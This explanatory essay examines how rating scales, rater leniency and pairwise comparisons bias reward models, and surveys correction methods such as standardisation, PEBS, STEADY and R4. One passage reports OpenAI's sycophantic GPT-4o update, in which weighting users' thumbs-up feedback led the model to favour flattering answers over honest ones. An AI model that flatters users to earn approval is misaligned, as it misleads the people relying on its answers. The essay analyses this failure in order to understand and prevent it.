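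Suppose a brilliant answer with one dangerous tip has 10 points for its strengths and 8 for its flaws, and a plain answer has 4 and 2. A rater looking for the better answer gives strengths full weight and flaws half weight. The brilliant answer scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the plain one 4 − 1 = 3, so the rater picks the brilliant one as better. A rater looking for the worse answer gives flaws full weight and strengths half weight. The brilliant answer then scores 5 − 8 = −3 and the plain one 2 − 2 = 0, so the rater picks the brilliant one as worse.

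The question would also affect how raters compare two answers with no good points, one with 8 bad points and one with 6. Both raters would rank the answers in the same order, but the gap between the answers would be 1 for the rater looking for the better answer and 2 for the other rater. When the gap is smaller, noise determines more of the choices, and the reward model learns a weaker difference.

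The suspicion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it changed the question only for the reward models and not for the annotators. To test it properly, researchers could ask half the annotators to pick the better answer and half to pick the worse, train a reward model on each set of choices, and compare how well the two models rank poor answers.

The closest existing test is in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, where Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) studied three models that judge texts by returning a choice or a score without an explanation. They asked each model for the worse of two texts, treated the other text as its preference, and checked how often this matched what people preferred.

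Reversing the question never significantly improved agreement with people. It made no significant difference for Perplexity Decider, while Jev's agreement on summaries fell by 4.5 percentage points. Clef Flash's agreement on helpfulness fell from 61.9% to 46.1%, and on 67.7% of pairs it chose the same answer as both the more and the less helpful. If it had ignored the reversal, agreement would have been about 38%. Clef Flash seems to have had trouble with the reversed question, so its results are weak evidence of how human annotators would respond.

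### What doesn't come from the ratings

Reward models also differ in ways that their training data can't fully explain. Across the models that Christian and colleagues tested, the average score for an answer to the "greatest thing" question ranged from −30.4 to +16.6. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so a reward model trained on them can't inherit the raters' neutral point. A developer who averages several reward models therefore has to put them on a common scale first.

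Most of these reward models also gave common words higher scores than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for the words' emotional value, the effect remained significant in two models for the "best" question, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". They suspect the effect comes from the reward models' base language models, which learned to predict common words before being trained on human preferences.

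Another pattern probably does come from the annotations. On a website where volunteers compare things, people and ideas, "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items. The reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that minority groups appear unusually often in training examples that annotators rejected as unsafe. If so, as with the bullet points, annotators objected to abuse and the reward models learned to mark down any mention of the people the abuse targeted.

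### When users press the thumbs

A thumbs-up button is a rating scale with two values and no midpoint. Users decide which answers to rate, so a person who presses the button fifty times a day counts fifty times as much as one who presses it once, unless the developer corrects for this. Users also rate answers to their own questions, so the developer can't randomly assign questions to raters, although it can randomly assign users to different versions of the model.

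OpenAI's accounts of its sycophantic GPT-4o update describe how such ratings can go wrong when a developer adds them to other rewards. In the first, from 29 April 2025, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", a passage Willison (2025) highlights.

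A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.6 from a model of users' thumbs, and a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 1.0 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.7 + 0.2*w*

The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below 0.5. A developer could raise the weight from 0 to 0.4 without changing which answer wins, but a further small increase, to just above 0.5, would reverse the result. The result also depends on the spread of the ratings. Doubling the difference between the two answers' thumbs scores, from 0.3 to 0.6, lowers the turning point from 0.5 to a third.

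OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. The company tested promising models on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further and called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, in a comment that *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces. OpenAI describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Together, these views suggest using thumbs-downs to find failures and giving thumbs-ups less weight. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes "may have played a part", so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

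Replacing thumbs-up ratings with comparisons wouldn't remove the tendency to favor agreeable answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe work by Sharma and others, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's own views.

### Language models as raters

Many developers now have a language model rate the answers, which removes fatigue and differences between annotators but not the effects of the scale. When Jo and colleagues changed the scale in their experiments, some texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds. The share that moved depended mostly on what the models were rating, and was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity.

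Toxicity was the only unipolar quality of the three, which may be why negative numbers affected its ratings so much. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic", and they placed many more texts in the top third of the scale. People seemed to interpret the German scale from −5 to +5 in a similar way, with 0 meaning an absence of success.

Suppose a model rating toxicity uses only the upper half of a scale from −5 to +5. A harmless comment that would get 0 on a 0-to-10 scale still gets 0, which is now the middle of the scale. A mildly toxic comment that would get 4 out of 10 gets +2, which is 70% of the way up and in the top third. A developer who converts the scores by position would conclude that the first comment is moderately toxic and the second extremely toxic. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities like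 toxicity.

Some of the other changes are less worrying because rounding could explain much of them. When the researchers let the models give any number on the scale instead of only whole numbers, scores moved by 0.146 of the scale's length on a three-point scale and by 0.078 on a 21-point scale. Rounding alone would move evenly spread scores by an average of 0.125 on a three-point scale, so it could explain most of the first change. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only 0.0125, so the models must have changed their scores for other reasons.

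A shift in scores matters less if the judge keeps the answers in the same order. Agrawal and Mamidi replaced the usual four or five levels of their rating scales with three or seven, each with its own description. With seven levels, Jev's humour scores fell by 7.6 points out of 100. With three, its relevance scores rose by 5.9 points. Jev's new scores still had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the old ones, so the order barely changed. Clef Flash was less stable on relevance, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The new scales changed both the number of levels and the wording, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

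Whether such a shift affects the trained model depends on how the developer uses the scores. If training subtracts the average score of several answers to the same prompt, a shift common to all of them cancels out. If the developer keeps only answers that score at least 60, a drop of 7.6 points excludes every answer that used to score between 60 and 67.5.

A judge's consistency can also be misleading, because repeating the same request doesn't show a developer whether irrelevant information would change the judge's choice. Perplexity Decider gave almost exactly the same result whenever Agrawal and Mamidi repeated a request. But when they told it that 80% of previous readers had preferred one joke and 20% the other, and then swapped the percentages, it changed its choice on 40.4% of pairs, even though its instructions were to judge only the text.

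The problem of the two raters can also arise with software judges. If a developer changes the scale halfway through a project, the older model's answers may be scored on one scale and the newer model's on another. One scale may then give higher scores than the other, just as a generous rater gives higher scores than a strict one, and scoring more answers in the same way won't close the gap. With a software judge, at least, this is easy to fix, because the developer can have it rescore all the old answers on the new scale.

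## Can biased ratings be corrected, or should comparisons replace them?

Developers can correct many of the differences between raters, but they need some way to tell a generous rater from one who saw better answers. Comparisons avoid this problem when the same person judges both items, but they don't measure how good either item is, and they keep any bias that affects which item people prefer. Several methods fall between corrected ratings and comparisons, and they often suit a project better than either.

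### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

The simplest correction, standardisation, needs nothing except the ratings:

corrected rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

In the earlier example, Raters A and B agreed about three clips but gave them different numbers. Standardisation brings them close together:

| Clip | A's rating | B's rating | A corrected | B corrected |
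|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 3 | 3 | −1.22 | −1.28 |
| Neutral | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Skilful | 7 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Small differences remain because the scale stops at 10. B's last rating would have been 11 but was recorded as 10, and no later correction can recover the missing point.

Standardisation assumes that all raters saw items with the same average quality and the same spread in quality. Suppose two people use the scale identically, but one rates a weak model's answers 2, 3 and 4, and the other rates a strong model's answers 7, 8 and 9. Both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. An answer rated 4 now scores higher than one rated 8, and the difference between the models has disappeared. The same difference is lost when people balance their own ratings around the midpoint, but with standardisation the developer still has the original ratings.

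Dividing by the spread can also exaggerate small differences. If a rater gives nineteen answers an 8 and one answer a 9, the 9 becomes +4.4, the highest standardised value possible with twenty ratings, even though the rater only slightly preferred that answer. The spread is also hard to estimate from a few ratings. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the estimate is typically off by about 24% with ten ratings and about 7% with a hundred.

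Assigning items at random makes standardisation safer. Another option is to have everyone rate the same reference items, then calculate each rater's average and spread from those items alone. If one person averages 7 on them and another averages 5, the difference must come from the raters.

### Borrowing information from other raters

Many datasets have no shared items. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a reward model's predictions as the common yardstick instead. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it gives each rater a separate line:

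rating = offset + gain × predicted reward + noise

The method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. Fit a line to each person's ratings.
3. Pull each person's offset and gain toward the group's average, and pull harder when the person has given few ratings.

The last step uses a weight ω:

estimate = ω × person's own value + (1 − ω) × group's value

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

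Here τ² is the true variance between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's own value. As the person gives more ratings, V shrinks toward 0 and the estimate moves from near the group's value toward the person's own.

For the PRISM dataset, Raj estimates a variance of 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for gains, with noise of about 23.5 points out of 100. Suppose the group has an offset of 60 and a gain of 10, while one rater has an offset of 80 and a gain of 16. If the predicted rewards for this rater's answers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, V is 23.5² divided by the number of ratings.

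| Ratings given | Weight on own offset | Estimated offset | Weight on own gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.56 | 71.1 | 0.22 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 76.1 | 0.49 | 12.9 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 78.5 | 0.74 | 14.4 |

Raj uses these lines to predict ratings, but a developer could also use them in reverse to correct ratings. Suppose the rater with six ratings gives a new answer a 90. The predicted reward is then (90 − 71.1) / 11.3, or 1.67, which a typical rater would express as about 77. A line fitted to that rater's six ratings alone would have turned the 90 into 66.

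Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, using ratings held back from the fitting.

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting a single line for everyone, but by only 1.7% compared with fitting a separate line for each person. Most of the benefit came from correcting offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting gains alone reduced it by 0.74%. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the improvement from PEBS fell to 5.88%.

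The pull toward the group matters most for people who have given few ratings. PEBS beat the single line once it had five ratings per person, but did worse with around three. Separate lines needed about twenty ratings per person to match the single line. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters overall. Raj warns that people with few ratings and unusual standards lose the most, since the method treats part of what makes them unusual as noise. Demographic information can't replace a person's own ratings, because only gender, of six characteristics, was reliably linked to offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

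PEBS also can't change which of two answers gets the higher score, as long as a person's gain is positive, because its correction is a straight line. The reward model agreed with people's choices on 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction. PEBS can therefore help only where the size of a score matters, such as when a developer averages ratings or adds several scores together.

The size of the reward also matters in reinforcement learning. In one of Raj's trials, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had drifted far enough from its starting point, but training on the corrected reward did not. But if the correction shrank the reward, it also made the penalty for drifting relatively stronger, so a developer might get the same result by raising that penalty.

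The reward model can also be wrong. If it has learned from lenient raters to overvalue bullet points, PEBS will treat their leniency as accuracy. Raj reduced this risk by training the reward model on preferences instead of ratings. But the software also centres the predicted rewards separately for each person, so a person's "offset" is their average rating. As with standardisation, that average partly depends on the quality of the answers they happened to see. This does no harm when predicting ratings, but a developer who wants to remove leniency should keep the predicted rewards on one common scale.

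### Finding where "good" begins

A straight line doesn't show which ratings mean approval. STEADY, the filter that Yu and colleagues introduced, looks for that boundary in each person's ratings. It works as follows:

1. Split the first 20 ratings at their average, calling those above it good and the rest bad.
2. Put each new rating into whichever group moves the two distributions further apart.
3. Give the rating a weight that depends on where it falls within its group.
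4. If the rating could plausibly belong to either group, move the lowest good rating to the bad group and the highest bad rating to the good group.
5. Use the weight as a positive reward for good ratings and a negative reward for bad ones.

Suppose the good ratings average 8 and the bad ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. A 9 then gets a weight of 1.75, because it is above the good group's average and so farther from the bad group. A 7 gets 0.75. But the published formula gives a 6 a weight of 0.91, even though a 6 is closer to the bad group than a 7 is. This looks like a misprint, since the weight is meant to show how clearly a rating belongs to its group.

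The researchers tested the filter on the ratings from their study of 90 online workers. They trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback, then ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Scores could range from −50 to 14.

| Training signal | Average score compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| "Good" and "bad" buttons, pressed by other workers | 4.22 lower |
| Ratings above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 lower |
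| Rating minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Ratings above the recent average count as good, the rest as bad | 6.07 lower |

All four differences were statistically significant. The signal that used the recent average as its boundary did worst, and it is the most similar to asking people to balance their ratings. The experiment can't show how much of STEADY's advantage came from its labels rather than its weights, because no agent used the labels alone.

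STEADY assumes that a person's ratings contain both approval and disapproval. That was reasonable in this experiment, since half of the robot's attempts succeeded and half failed. But if a well-trained agent did nothing wrong, STEADY would still divide its ratings into two groups and penalize the lower one.

### Keeping only classes or their order

A developer who doubts that equal steps in rating mean equal steps in quality can ignore the size of the steps. The method in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, which treats ratings as classes, adds up the rewards that the model predicts for a clip, rescales the total *R* to lie between 0 and 1, and sets boundaries *B* between the classes. The probability of class *i* is then proportional to

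exp(−k × (R − Bᵢ) × (R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where *k* reflects how consistent the person is. The expression is largest when *R* lies halfway between the two boundaries of the class.

The boundaries depend on how often the person uses each class. If someone calls two of ten clips bad, three okay and five good, the first boundary goes between the clips with the second- and third-lowest predictions. If a stricter person calls five bad, three okay and two good, the boundaries move, so the model can learn the same rewards from both people. A developer who pools several people's ratings would need separate boundaries for each person.

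To see how many rating classes work best, one of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales of two to eight classes. The robot learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight, but this result comes from one person's ratings and only three training runs for each number of classes.

In a larger experiment, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and another 30 minutes comparing pairs. Robots trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding, though they liked the two methods equally. But each comparison shows two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing. The experiment used only two rating classes, so it provides little evidence about finer scales.

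Treating ratings as classes has a cost, because training pulls every clip in a class toward the middle of that class. A person may call two clips "good" and still think one is clearly better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, a method that avoids this by using only the order of the classes. At each step of training, R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and minimises the average of

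(predicted rank − class)²

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss, which is their mean, is 0.67. The loss is 0 when the model puts the clips in the right order, however far apart their rewards are.

If the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the person's true rewards, R4's loss is provably lowest for exactly those reward functions that put every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. Random errors do little harm as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. But a reward function can order the clips correctly and still favor the wrong policy, as in the earlier example of the cautious and bold policies. R4 can't fix this, because the order doesn't show whether "excellent" is slightly or vastly better than "decent".

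The researchers also tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants could choose and extend their own scales, so the number of classes ranged from 4 to 12, and some classes contained a single clip. Robots trained with R4 on 100 of each person's ratings did significantly better than robots trained on the same ratings with the class-based method. The hopping robot's average score was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the class-based method, and the arm's was −27.7 and −44.6, respectively.

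R4 can therefore work with scales that people choose themselves, but nobody in the study used a fixed scale, so the study can't show that this freedom improved the ratings. The researchers also trained a separate reward model for each person, so a 3 on one person's four-step scale never had to mean the same as a 3 on another's twelve-step scale. A developer who combines people's ratings would have to make sure that R4 ranks each clip only against clips the same person rated.

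### What a comparison cancels

If the same person rates two items, their offset disappears from the difference:

(offset + gain × v₁) − (offset + gain × v₂) = gain × (v₁ − v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the felt values of the two items. The gain still affects the size of the difference, but not which item the rater picks. Crowding good items together at the top of the scale doesn't change the pick either, as long as the rater still notices which item is better.

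A simple choice between two answers discards the size of the difference between them. An answer rated 9 against one rated 2 counts as one win, and so does a 6 against a 5. Developers can recover some of this information from how often each answer wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that wins 60% of the time has a reward advantage of 0.41, and one that wins 95% of the time has an advantage of 2.94. But the win rate measures how reliably people notice a difference, not how much it matters. An answer with a misspelt name and an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug might each lose 95% of the time to a corrected copy, and the reward model would then learn the same penalty for both.

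### Are comparisons better if people are equally biased?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, compare the two kinds of feedback mathematically. A contextual bandit is a task in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. The researchers assume that bias can distort the size of ratings but that a better action always gets a higher rating on average. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward:

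| True reward | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |

The two poor actions now look almost the same, so an agent needs many more ratings to tell them apart. If comparisons have no such bias, the agent's expected loss from imperfect choices falls at least as fast as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of judgements. With the biased ratings, it can fall as slowly as 1/*n*^¼. At these rates, halving the loss takes 4 times as many comparisons or 16 times as many ratings.

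Another of their results, which seems worse for ratings, is that a standard cautious algorithm may keep choosing a bad action however many ratings it gets if the data rarely include some actions. But the proof depends on rating errors of unlimited size, which can't occur on a bounded scale.

Ji and colleagues then give comparisons the same bias as ratings, and the advantage disappears. For a choice between two actions with average ratings from 0 to 1, they prove that

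ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. If the ratings themselves can't leave the range from 0 to 1, σ² is at most 0.25, so the agent would need fewer than a sixteenth as many ratings as comparisons.

That figure probably overstates the case for ratings, because in the model of comparisons, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one only 73% of the time, and real people surely do better. The result does show that comparisons are not automatically better than ratings. Their benefit depends on people being less biased, or less noisy, when they compare than when they rate.

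The researchers conclude that people are probably less biased when comparing, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. But comparisons could have succeeded for other reasons, such as cancelling constant shifts in a rater's scores. The theory leaves out this advantage because it treats a constant shift as harmless and doesn't include differences between raters. It also assumes that bias never changes the order of two actions, so it doesn't cover people who give partial credit for different things, as participants did in the card game.

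### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and comparisons of the same answers often give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate an early open chatbot's answers from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned the ratings into preferences and checked them against the comparisons for 500 pairs.

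| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agreed | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings had a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The paper reports that the two kinds of judgement disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved ties. Only about one pair in seven had opposite winners. Still, agreement was low at about 40%, compared with the 33% expected from the same proportions of wins and ties if the two kinds of judgement were unrelated.

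People who do the same task also disagree, so the change of method may not be the main reason ratings and comparisons differ. The researchers found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point whenever only one side called the answers equal. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Switching from ratings to comparisons therefore seems to cause about as much disagreement as switching annotators, although the two figures may not combine people's judgements in the same way.

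Bansal and colleagues suggest that people look for different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them, but their evidence is inconsistent. They state in their summary that people rate dense answers higher and favour accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss, however, people who compared the answers preferred the dense one, and people who rated them marked it down.

The choice of method also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, then had people judge the selected answers against another model's.

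| How people judged the answers | Gain from the ratings-trained model | Gain from the comparison-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in the percentage of answers that beat the other model's. Each method seems to favour the model trained on the same kind of data, though the 0.7-point gap in the second row could easily be chance. With only 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The comparison-trained model's advantage when people compared answers is better supported, but still not certain.

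Language models that compare answers have biases of their own. GPT-3.5's choice could depend on which answer came first, so Bansal and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice changed. Ties made up 47.1% of the results, but some may be pairs that the model judged equal both times, so the figure doesn't show how often the order decided the outcome. Asking twice was one reason the comparisons cost $600, while the ratings cost $150. It also doesn't remove other influences, such as the invented reader preferences that swayed Perplexity Decider.

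Comparisons may also give too much weight to trivial features. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but a judge slightly prefers the more confident tone of one. On a 1-to-7 scale, both answers may get a 6. In a comparison, the confident answer wins, and if this happens often, the reward model learns a clear preference for confidence. This sensitivity to small differences helps when the difference matters, such as when one explanation is clearer.

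### Between a rating and a comparison

A slider between two items records which one the rater prefers and by how much, and it helped robots learn better in the experiments described earlier. The rater's offset cancels, as it does in a simple choice. A rater can also use the slider to show which of two excellent answers is better, even if both would get 10 out of 10 on a rating scale.

Comparisons don't cancel differences in gain, because some people still move far along the scale for small differences between responses. This may be one reason the two companies that collected NVIDIA's comparisons returned such different spreads of ratings. A developer can divide each person's ratings by their typical distance from the centre of the scale, without subtracting an average, but this is safe only if everyone saw pairs that differed by similar amounts. Randomly swapping which response appears on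 each side also keeps a habit of leaning left or right from favouring one model.

Raters can also place several answers to the same prompt on one line. Suppose one rater places four answers at 40, 55, 57 and 72, and a more generous rater places them at 55, 70, 72 and 87. Subtracting each line's average turns both sets into −16, −1, 1 and 16. The four marks give six comparisons and also show that the middle two answers are nearly equal. With standardisation across a whole batch, a generous rater can be mistaken for an easy prompt or a better model. Subtracting the line's average avoids this because both raters judged the same answers.

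Placing answers on one line requires people to keep several in mind at once, so it suits short answers better than long reports. The distances also depend on which answers share the line, so adding a terrible one will probably push the others closer together. If the developer keeps the original positions as well as the corrected ones, they can still get some idea of whether all the answers were poor.

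Another approach keeps ordinary ratings but combines them more carefully. Suppose three people rate two answers on a 1-to-7 scale. The first answer gets 5, 6 and 6, and the second gets 5, 5 and 6. Two of the three people rated the answers equally, but the averages differ, at 5.67 and 5.33. The average of three such ratings can take 19 values instead of 7, so ties are less likely. Using the median instead would protect against one careless rater but bring back many of the ties.

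A difference between averages isn't always meaningful, however. If each rating has random noise of about 1 point, the difference between two averages of three typically varies by 0.8, more than twice the gap of 0.33 in this example. A developer who records only the winner treats a very uncertain result as definite. It is better to train on the size of the difference or to give uncertain pairs less weight. If different people rated the two answers, their offsets also need correcting before averaging.

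Developers can also use ratings and comparisons at different stages of training. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests, but does not test, using ratings first to teach an agent roughly which behaviour is good, and then comparisons to refine the details. This makes sense because early clips vary widely enough for a few rating classes to tell them apart, whereas later clips may nearly all be rated "good".

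### What each method corrects, assumes and discards

| Method | What it corrects | What it assumes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Offset and gain | Everyone saw items of similar quality and variety | Real differences between batches |
| PEBS | Offset and gain, even with few ratings per person | Ratings follow a straight line, and the reward model is a fair yardstick | Some of what makes unusual raters different |
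| STEADY | An unknown neutral point | Each person's ratings include both approval and disapproval | The original distances between ratings |
| Classes (*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*) | Uneven steps, and strict or lenient use of the classes | Boundaries are fitted separately for each person | Differences within a class |
| Order of classes (R4) | Uneven steps, without forcing a class to be uniform | Better items get higher ratings on average | The size of the steps |
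| Comparison | Offset, gain and uneven steps | The same person judges both items | Strength of preference and absolute quality |
| Slider between two items | Offset | People use similar gains, or the developer corrects them | Absolute quality |
| Several items on one line | Offset, after subtracting the line's average | People can judge all the items together | Absolute quality, unless the developer keeps the original positions |
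| Average of several ratings | Random noise and many ties | Raters' biases balance out, or the developer has corrected them | Disagreement between people |
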